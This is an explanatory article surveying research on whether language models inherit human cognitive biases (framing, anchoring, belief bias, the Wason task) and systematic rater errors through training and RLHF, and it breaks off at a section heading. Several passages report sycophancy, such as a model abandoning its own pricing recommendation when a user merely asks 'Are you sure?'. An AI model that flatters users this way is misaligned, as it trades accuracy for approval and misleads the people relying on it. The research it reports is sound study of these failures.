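# Evidence that language models inherit human cognitive biases and rater errors

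## What does it mean to say that a language model inherits a human error?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of the material it is trained on comes from people: books, web pages, forum posts, example answers written by contractors, and paid raters' judgments of which of two answers is better. Many human mistakes are predictable. People choose differently between the same options when the wording changes, and they tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving language models the tests that psychologists devised for people, and have often found similar errors. It is harder to establish whether the models acquired those errors from people and, if so, by which route and how strongly.

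### How human judgement enters a model

A language model can inherit human errors by learning to reproduce what people wrote (imitation) or by learning to produce what people approve of (feedback).

Imitation begins with pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually follows. This procedure does not reward truth, so a model can learn a misconception that recurs on thousands of pages just as it learns the boiling point of water. The same text also contains corrections of the misconception and psychology textbooks that describe the biases, so it is not obvious in advance which of these a model will reproduce when asked a question.

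A base model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with suitable answers, in a stage called instruction tuning. One dataset used for this, Flan, gathers more than 1,000 language tasks, while another, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) point out in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that such datasets often include human-written answers that involve reasoning and decisions. The model can therefore pick up human habits of judgement at this stage too.

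Writing good answers is slow and expensive, and judging them is quicker. So developers next show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers, which is called a preference label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating interface among the factors that influence these judgements.

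Raters cannot judge every answer that a model generates in training, so a second model, called a reward model, takes each request and answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The raters' choices are the reward model's only evidence about quality. If raters consistently favour a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model that fits its data well will score that kind of answer highly.

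The last step is optimisation, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In this step, the model can learn to produce answers that no person wrote, provided they score well.

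Some training signals do not come from human raters. Developers can use a program to check a calculation or run a piece of code, and they use the results as rewards where the task allows. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers using a list of written rules. People still write the rules and choose the tasks, but they no longer judge each answer.

### What counts as an error, and how researchers score it

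A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm. Without a norm, there is no basis for calling either of two different answers wrong. *CogBias* (2026), a study that measures cognitive biases in language models, states the norm for each family of biases. Some biases depart from Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a belief, or from expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. The framing effect, a change of choice when someone describes the same options in different words, violates the principle of invariance, which says that such rewording should not affect the choice. For example, a treatment should be equally appealing whether it is described as having a 90% survival rate or 10% mortality. Confirmation bias departs from the norm of weighing evidence evenly. Belief bias, the habit of calling an argument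 valid because its conclusion is believable, departs from logic.

Applying the term "cognitive bias" to a machine need not imply that the machine thinks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, keeps the phrase for convenience but uses it neutrally to mean "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance". The word "bias" can also cause confusion because language-technology researchers often use it for the unequal treatment of social groups. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, devoted a conference tutorial to the different methodological assumptions of the two disciplines.

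To measure a bias, researchers usually give a model two nearly identical prompts. The control prompt is neutral, and the treatment prompt adds one element that would sway a person. An item that Itzhak and colleagues reproduce tests anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The control prompt asks only for the share. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks for the share. Both offer the same eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The item comes from the benchmark of 30,000 tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024).

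The difference between the two answers, normalised to lie between −1 and 1, is the bias score. In its simplified form it is

k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the answer to the control prompt, a₂ the answer to the treatment prompt, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a shift in the human direction comes out positive. Suppose a model answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it. The score is then 20/70, or about 0.29. A negative score means that the model moved the opposite way from people, and an average near zero means no consistent movement.

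Two features of this score limit what it can prove. First, the score divides by the larger answer, so the same 20-point shift counts for more at the low end of the scale. A shift from 10% to 30% scores 0.67. Second, the score assumes that the anchor should not affect the answer, but a listener may reasonably suppose that someone who asks about 74% has a reason for choosing that number, and take it as a hint. The benchmark's software draws the anchor without regard to the case, so the number carries no information, but the prompt does not tell the model this. Some of what the score counts as anchoring could therefore be ordinary conversational inference, in both models and people.

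### Four claims in one word

"Inherit" runs together four claims that call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model makes errors. Showing this takes only a standard for correct answers and a set of matched prompts. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models.

A stronger claim is that the model errs in the same direction as people. This held for most, but not all, of the biases in the same benchmark. On status quo bias, the human preference for leaving things as they are, the models on average leaned firmly towards change. They also showed the reverse of the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell winning assets too soon and hold on to losing ones. A model can therefore be systematically wrong in a way that people typically are not.

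An even stronger claim is that the model errs to the same degree as people and on the same items. To support it, researchers need people's answers to the same questions, because a bias score alone compares a model only with itself. Suppose that people and a model each misjudge three arguments out of ten. The equal totals may well be a coincidence if the three arguments differ, but a match on the same three calls for an explanation.

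Most people who say that a language model inherits a human error mean that the model makes the error because it learned it from human data. Malberg and colleagues think it likely that human biases "creep into" models through training, since the data, the instructions and the feedback all come from people. This argument relies on the opportunity for biases to be passed on and on the resemblance between human and model errors. But the resemblance could have other causes, since any system that relies on shortcuts may make the same errors, whoever supplied its data. Settling the question requires changing the training and checking whether the bias changes with it, as Itzhak and colleagues did when they swapped instruction datasets between models.

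The causal claim does not imply the weaker claims about resemblance. For example, management books warn at length against clinging to the status quo, and a model that overvalues change might have learned to do so from that advice. Its error would then come from human text, even though people don't typically make that error.

A model's error resembles the human error even less when the model learns it from feedback. A model that imitates a biased writer repeats the writer's mistake, but a model trained on a biased rater's feedback learns to cater to the rater's mistake. A rater who mistakes length for quality need not write long answers herself, but the model she trains may. If she prefers answers that agree with her, the model may learn sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief at the expense of accuracy. *CogBias* puts such tendencies, including agreeable or wordy answers, in a separate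 family and attributes them to what scored well in training.

### Why a steady lean is worse than noise

Raters often disagree and make mistakes, but much of this does little harm unless the mistakes lean the same way. Suppose a question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and 60% of raters prefer the correct one. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, as if raters had clicked the wrong button, the correct answer keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the other answer's. It still leads, with 0.48 + 0.08, or 56%. Random flipping shrinks a majority but cannot overturn it unless more than half the labels flip.

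If we set the clicking aside and the incorrect answer draws 15 percentage points of support away from the correct one, perhaps because of its confident tone, the correct answer falls to 45% and loses.

Collecting more labels helps when the errors are random flips, but with the steady lean it increases certainty about the wrong answer. With random flips, the correct answer falls behind in about one in ten batches of 100 labels, and in fewer than one in ten thousand batches of 1,000. With the steady lean, the correct answer still comes out ahead by luck in about one in seven batches of 100, but in fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000.

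Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the observed rate at which raters prefer an answer as p₀ + fδ. Here p₀ is the rate among undistorted raters, f is the share of labels that come from distorting conditions, and δ is the shift those conditions cause. The observed rate does not depend on the number of labels. The 15-point lean above could come from a 30-point shift in half the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are writing about raters under sustained stress. Their paper proposes a hypothesis with illustrative values, and they have not measured f or δ in real preference data.

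They add that raters who share an employer, a rulebook and a schedule may make the same mistakes. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement among such raters is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, and quality checks that discard dissenting labels will not remove an error the group shares.

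A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a system to predict simulated human ratings from the scores of several AI judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, the system still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. Performance dropped more severely when the corrupted raters consistently scored too high or too low, or kept their ratings within a narrow band. The system explained less than 40% of the variation once half of the raters were affected in these ways. Because the two contamination levels differ, these figures don't show exactly how much worse consistent errors are than random ones.

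The bias score depends on the same distinction. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked its answers at random. Its scores averaged 0.54 in absolute value, compared with 0.36 for the language models. With signs included, the program's scores cancelled out to an average of almost exactly zero, while most of the models had positive average scores.

Raters can disagree without making either kind of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes mistaken labels from ambiguous preferences, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. If raters split 60–40 for this reason, they differ in taste, and the minority has not violated any norm.

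### What depends on the answer

Many proposals for making AI systems safe use human judgement as the standard of good behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges the difficulty that RLHF optimises a model for what raters endorse, which includes some things they would reject on reflection. The plan aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. If human errors were mostly random, adding raters would bring feedback closer to that ideal, but systematic errors remain until someone identifies and corrects for them.

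Google DeepMind's document names two general remedies: keep raters out of situations that produce extreme bias, or build a model of human bias and use it to work backwards from the flawed judgement to the sound one. The second is hard because, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes, any behaviour fits more than one explanation. An odd choice may reveal an unusual goal or a flaw in how the person pursued an ordinary one. A rater who keeps choosing the longer answer may want detail, or may be tired and treating length as a sign of effort, and her labels look the same either way. In the paper's experiments, it was very difficult to separate goals from flaws even when the learning system had access to some of the true goals.

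Raters can partly make up for their biases as long as they know things the model does not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on human checking of AI answers and concluded that this knowledge had probably contributed to the good results. They expect the advantage to shrink as models become more capable, which would leave raters more dependent on their own biased judgement.

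## Do models change their answers when a question is reworded or an irrelevant number is added?

Most tests of framing and anchoring in language models are based on experiments that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran on people in the 1970s and early 1980s. Their results also serve as a human baseline, although few of the later studies gave people and models the same questions.

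### The human experiments

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody intervened. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% chose the sure programme. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure programme. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the 50-percentage-point gap came from the wording.

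In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 anchoring experiment, participants spun a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then estimated the percentage. Scribbr's *What Is Anchoring Bias?* reports that the typical estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants a few seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, the median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the sequence in descending order, starting with 8 × 7, and 512 among those who saw it in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed far too close to the first few steps of their calculation.

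These effects depend on how people encounter the number. In the wheel experiment, participants had to compare the anchor with the quantity before estimating it. The evidence is weaker for numbers that just happen to be nearby. In *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor cites a 2008 study that found an effect from such incidental anchors, and a much larger replication of one of its experiments that found none.

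### From GPT-3 to thirty biases

In work published in 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, a series of tasks from cognitive psychology. They were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in such experiments. GPT-3 made the conjunction error in the "Linda" problem. After reading a sketch of a politically active woman, it judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 did well on many of the other problems, but small changes to their wording could make its answers badly wrong. The original problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, so GPT-3 may have mostly been recalling the answers when it got the familiar versions right.

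Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) tested models on decisions instead of textbook puzzles, but covered only five biases, including framing and anchoring, and one setting, student admissions. Malberg and colleagues built their benchmark partly to cover more biases and settings. For each of 25 industry groups, they had GPT-4o propose eight managers and a decision for each manager, then used the resulting 200 scenarios to fill in test templates for 30 biases. They checked 300 of the finished tests by hand and found flaws in three.

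The 20 models' bias scores averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, two of the five strongest biases in the benchmark. Scores varied widely between models, particularly for anchoring, where Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67, GPT-4o scored 0.60, and WizardLM-2 7B, a small open model, scored −0.05. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.10 for framing and 0.15 for anchoring, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the tests, so its low scores do not necessarily indicate sound judgement.

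All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and no people took the tests for comparison. The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. *CogBias* reran tests from the benchmark on three models in 2026 and reported the shift in percentage points instead. Across anchoring and several other judgement biases, the bias-inducing element moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a fifth of the answers counted as biased. Upward and downward shifts can cancel out in such an average, but the effect appears smaller than a reader might assume from a score of 0.4.

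### Framing in product reviews

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) compared models with people directly by giving both the same sentences in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. Their dataset, WildFrame, starts from 1,000 statements in Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each one. For example, to a reviewer's complaint that aspartame causes memory loss and stomach trouble, it added that this had encouraged the reviewer to eat more healthily. Five people then judged whether each whole statement was positive or negative, and the researchers counted how many chose the sentiment of the added clause. Four of the five judged the aspartame statement positive.

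Eleven models judged the same statements, and every model's shifts correlated with the human ones. GPT-3.5 had the lowest coefficient, at 0.52, followed by GPT-4o at 0.57. GPT-5-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the test, reached 0.61, which means that the human shifts account for about 37% of the variation in the model's. For people and all but one of the models, a positive clause changed the verdict on a negative statement more often than a negative clause changed the verdict on a positive one.

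Lior and colleagues also found a pattern in the statements on which all five people agreed and GPT-5-mini did not. When a reviewer loved a product but found it too expensive, people treated the price as a minor reservation, while the model tended to base its judgment on the complaint. When a statement about something terrible, such as childhood abuse, ended with a thought about resilience, people often accepted the consoling ending, while the model still judged the statement negative.

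WildFrame measures how closely models resemble people, and it is less informative about error. The added clause usually contains a new fact or opinion, which can justify a different verdict. Someone who reads that a product is good value, and then that its quality is poor, has a reason to change their mind. Two further tests help to separate the effect of new content from that of new wording. When a second model was told to rephrase the added clauses but keep the facts the same, more than 70% of positive and negative labels stayed the same. When it wrote new clauses with different content, about 55% of the verdicts on individual statements changed. The models therefore responded largely to what the clause reported. Still, up to 30% of labels in the first test changed although the facts were supposed to be the same, which is closer to framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. People judged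 only the original clauses, so there is no comparable figure for humans.

### Were some models more biased than people?

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4 for ten biases in medical recommendations. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a short clinical case with the same facts and asked GPT-4 to answer as each of 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival statistics for the operation, and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality statistics. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier studies of a similar case.

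GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten tests. Every answer listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing blood, but only 26% did when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. Knowing the outcome had a larger effect. 85% of answers called a treatment inappropriate when the patient did badly, and none did when the patient did well. The exception was base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. Clinicians often make this mistake, but GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly in over 90% of answers, whether the disease was common or rare.

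Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its other biases were the opposite of human ones. For example, it became less likely to order a test when the patient pressed for one. Both models were trained on large amounts of human text, so training on such text does not by itself determine which biases a model will show or in which direction.

The percentages for physicians and the model are also less directly comparable than they appear. The physicians were different people, but the 500 clinicians were one model given 500 descriptions, and the descriptions made no significant difference to the degree of bias. If the word "mortality" made every decision-maker slightly less likely to choose surgery, by the same amount, then among physicians with widely differing views it would change the choices of only the few who were nearly undecided.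 It could change most of the model's 500 answers if they were all similar and nearly undecided to begin with. A larger gap may therefore reflect more uniform answers rather than a stronger effect on each decision. WildFrame offers some support for this explanation, since the models' judgements varied less than those of the human raters.

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with samples of people on moral dilemmas in which acting would break a moral rule but lead to a better result overall. People often judge a harm caused by acting more severely than an equal harm caused by doing nothing, which is called omission bias. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so whether this preference is an error depends on the moral theory.

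Their second finding does not depend on that dispute. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. Such a model can answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the person asks whether to keep quiet. These answers contradict each other under any moral theory. The models therefore showed one exaggerated human tendency and one that the human participants did not share.

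### How far does an anchor pull?

Researchers commonly express the strength of an anchor with the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced for people in 1995:

anchoring index = (typical estimate after the high anchor − typical estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

In the wheel experiment, the estimate was 45 with an anchor of 65, and 25 with an anchor of 10. The index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Unlike the bias score, the index accounts for how far apart the anchors were.

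*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested eleven models on a new set of questions called SynAnchors. Anchoring was widespread, but weaker in the larger models. It was weakest, though still present, in the models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), a pricing experiment, found the effect in only two of its models, GPT-4o (an index of about 0.13 on the scale above) and GPT-4.5 (about 0.06). The other models gave the same price whatever the anchor.

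Such results can differ because of how the test was designed, not only because the models differ. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports a single anchoring study run in 2,430 ways. The runs combined nine models with three role instructions, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, and five estimation questions. They also varied whether the model had to compare the anchor with the quantity, read it as part of the case or saw it only in passing, and whether the analysis left out extreme answers. The conclusion about whether models anchor at all changed with these choices. A study that reports only one combination can therefore find or miss an effect largely because of its design.

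A model tested on familiar questions may be recalling what it has read about the wheel experiment and its results. To reduce this risk, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used different questions and anchors. It measured how the anchor changed the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, so memory of the classic experiment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The size of the shifts varied substantially between models.

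Anchors also affect models when they negotiate with one another or grade one another's work. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations and instructed the seller model to use anchoring on the buyer. They concluded that anchoring influences models as it does people, although reasoning models were less susceptible. When a model grades an answer, a score from an earlier evaluation can act as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that such scores make the new evaluation less independent.

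In the SynAnchors tests, anchors unrelated to the question pulled the models' estimates less than related ones did. AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, tests 14 models with both plausible and irrelevant anchors and varies how the number enters the prompt.

### When the frame or the anchor is evidence

Someone who responds to an anchor or a frame has not necessarily made a mistake, because both are often informative in ordinary conversation. A seller's opening price is a clue to what the seller thinks the goods are worth, and an earlier examiner's score is evidence of an essay's quality. A doctor who chooses to say that 90% of patients survive may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. Even in the disease problem, the statement that a programme will save 200 people leaves out the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean "at least 200".

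A model can still give too much weight to a cue that may be informative. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a user suggested a price and then challenged the model's own recommendation by asking "Are you sure?" Claude often abandoned its recommendation and adopted the user's price, while ChatGPT revised more cautiously. Some revision is reasonable because the user may well know something about the product. But Claude often gave way even when the suggested price was implausible, and asking "Are you sure?" adds no information about the price. This is closer to sycophancy than to anchoring on a random number from a wheel.

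Two prompts can state the same facts and still suggest different conclusions through their wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) had evaluators score each rewritten case and mark it down for invented or omitted facts, which guards against the kind of addition that complicates WildFrame but not against hints in the wording. One solution is to ask a question whose correct answer no hint could change. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) give the example of two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so choosing the second because "success" sounds better is an error. Random guessing would pick the second surgeon half the time. Across all the study's framing questions, Microsoft's phi-4 gave the biased answer in about 18% of cases and its smaller Phi-3.5-mini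 in about 74%.

Another solution is to tell the model that the number is random. Jhang (2026) did this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, testing models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of 50 factual questions came with a high anchor, 1.5 times the true value, and a low anchor, the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, which made it worthless as evidence. In the other, the prompt attributed it to a reliable reference source.

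Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so it compares ratios instead of differences. If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600, a ratio of 2.25. If the model then estimates 1,000 and 800, a ratio of 1.25, the index is ln 1.25 / ln 2.25, or about 0.28.

With the random anchors, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95. Its estimates followed the anchors almost completely, although the prompt stated that the numbers were random, so they carried no useful information. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang's pre-specified test did not detect an effect above zero for Sonnet 5.5, but this does not show that there is no effect.

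The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to interpret. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had already memorized too many of the answers, and Jhang withdrew their anchoring results from the main tests. A model that has memorized a mountain's height does not need to estimate it, so there is no estimate for an anchor to shift. Resistance on such questions does not show that a random number would have no effect when the model sets a budget or a price, because those tasks have no memorized answer.

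Changing the form of the answer could also strengthen or weaken the pull. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while the index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The same study includes a small framing test with computable answers. The prompt gives either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asks for the combined chance of success. For example, if one group makes up three-fifths of the total and has a 55% success rate, and the other has a 25% success rate, the answer is 43% in either version. Asking the models to attach weights to their estimates widened the gap between the two versions by 3.9 percentage points. The failure version also requires an extra subtraction, so arithmetic errors may explain part of any gap.

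Jhang also tested current models on everyday decisions. Some prompts labelled one option as the status quo or the default and explained that the label was random. In others, an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended that option. The random labels had no reliable effect in any of the planned tests, whereas the recommendation shifted every model's choices by more than five percentage points. A sensible person would respond in much the same way, because only the recommendation carried information. The study is a single preprint, and its tests could have missed small effects.

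## Do models judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, as in this syllogism, a short argument with two premises: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid because the premises would still be true if roses were animals. Hardly anyone would accept the same argument with cows in place of roses.

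Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which would lead someone to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about cows. To measure it, researchers combine valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, as in the table below. The percentages come from an experiment in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). They are the share of 24 students who accepted each type of argument, though the students judged arguments about subjects other than roses and cows.

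| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Everything that needs water is a flower. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. (92% accepted this type) | Everything that needs water is a flower. Cows need water. Therefore cows are flowers. (46%) |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. (92%) | All flowers need water. Cows need water. Therefore cows are flowers. (8%) |

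The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief favoured the same answer, but only 27% when the two conflicted. The 27% is the average of the 46% who accepted the valid argument and the 8% who rejected the invalid one.

The flower example has another possible explanation. A reader who takes "all flowers need water" to mean that everything that needs water is a flower would accept the argument about roses whether or not they believed its conclusion. Evans and colleagues ruled this out by using only premises that mean the same thing when their terms are swapped. In one problem, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises could still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

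*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) analysed 22 studies with 993 participants. It reported that believable conclusions made people readier to answer "valid" whatever the argument, but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The students' answers might suggest instead that people stop reasoning once they like a conclusion, because validity made no difference to how often they accepted believable conclusions but made a difference of 38 percentage points for unbelievable ones.

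### Three reasoning tasks for people and models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models share this weakness. The final version appeared in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. A content effect is the gain in accuracy when a problem's subject matter supports the correct answer, compared with problems where it conflicts with the answer or is arbitrary. Belief bias in syllogisms is one example.

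The simplest of their three tasks was natural language inference, deciding what follows from a statement. A typical problem is to complete "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…". If the comparison is reversed, the correct answer is that puddles are bigger than seas, which contradicts common knowledge. The second task was to judge whether a syllogism was valid, and the third was the Wason selection task, a puzzle about checking a rule.

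The researchers created new problems so that models could not rely on memorised answers. For the inference task, another language model generated 100 comparisons, and the researchers removed the false or subjective ones by hand. They wrote 12 groups of four syllogisms. Each group uses the same three things to fill the four cells of a table like the one above. For the Wason task, they wrote 12 realistic rules and 12 arbitrary ones. They also made versions of all three tasks with invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps", about which neither people nor models should have strong beliefs.

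The researchers tested five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2 called Flan-PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers instead of asking it to write one. For the syllogisms and the Wason task, they treated the answer whose probability the question raised most as the model's choice, because a model may assign a high probability to certain wording whatever the question. In 2023, 625 people from the UK answered one problem from each task. The researchers later recruited another 360 and offered them a 50-pence bonus for solving the Wason problem.

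People and models were nearly always right on the inference task, and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of content on accuracy in either.

The syllogisms were harder, and belief had a large effect on both people and every model. The coefficients in the preprint's statistical tables imply that Chinchilla judged 75% of the arguments correctly when belief and logic agreed and 44% when they conflicted. The figures were 85% and 27% for the smaller PaLM 2, and 92% and 50% for Flan-PaLM 2. Random guessing would give 50%, so the smaller PaLM 2 mostly followed belief when the two conflicted. Its scores are close to those of the students in 1983, though the arguments differed.

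People and the three stronger models also tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed, but the logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this difference. Yet when the researchers gave Chinchilla a list of possible conclusions and asked which one followed, it did far better than chance and showed relatively little bias. Its errors on single arguments therefore do not show that it was unable to follow the logic.

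Lampinen and colleagues also compared individual syllogisms within the same condition to see whether people and models erred on the same ones. When people got one syllogism right 10 percentage points more often than another, models got it right about 5 points more often on average. On the inference task, the difference for models was about 2.5 points. On both tasks, models also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer to answer. These similarities may arise simply because people and models respond to the same features of the wording.

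### The Wason selection task

In the abstract form of the Wason task, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the question is which ones a person must turn over to check the rule.

The correct answer is to turn the D and the 7, but many people choose the D and the 3. A D with any number other than 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. The F is irrelevant because the rule only concerns cards with a D, and the 3 is irrelevant because the rule allows a 3 with any letter.

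The two correct cards require different inferences. Choosing D requires modus ponens, the step from "if D then 3" and "D" to "3". Choosing 7 requires modus tollens, the step from "if D then 3" and "not 3" to "not D". According to *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2023), the vast majority of people apply modus ponens correctly even in difficult versions of the task, so their trouble is mainly with the 7 card.

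One of Lampinen and colleagues' realistic versions has the same logic. A parent's rule is that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. Each of four cards represents a child, with the child's activity on one side and whether their homework is done on the other. The visible sides read "playing video games", "eating dinner", "homework is done" and "homework is not done". The parent needs to check the homework of the child who is playing and the activity of the child who has not finished, because the other two cannot be breaking the rule.

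People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Most people did no better than this, even on realistic rules. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did better on realistic rules. For a rule of typical difficulty, the fitted coefficients imply that these slower participants were right about 16% of the time on arbitrary rules and 38% on realistic ones, compared with about 8% and 12% for faster participants.

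The gap was much bigger for the larger PaLM 2 model, which scored about 13% on arbitrary rules and 88% on realistic ones. GPT-3.5 scored about 11% and 73%. Difficulty varied widely from rule to rule for these models, so their averages over all the rules would be less extreme. Realistic content also helped the smaller PaLM 2 and Flan-PaLM 2, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

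Models resembled people less in the errors they made than in how content affected them. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, which is called matching bias. Models did this less, but they more often chose a card such as F, to which the rule does not apply. People's success on a particular rule also did not predict models' success on it. Some of the models' error patterns depended on the scoring method, and were closer to the human patterns when the researchers used the raw probabilities of the answers.

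In a further test, the researchers mixed parts of realistic rules into nonsensical ones, such as a requirement that doctors have a parachute, to separate the effect of familiar words from that of familiar rules. The models still did well above chance, while people generally did poorly. When a rule directly contradicted expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, the models fell to around chance. Familiar content therefore helped the models even when the rule made no sense, but contradicting what they had learned seemed to interfere with their reasoning.

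### Human-like errors that do not involve belief

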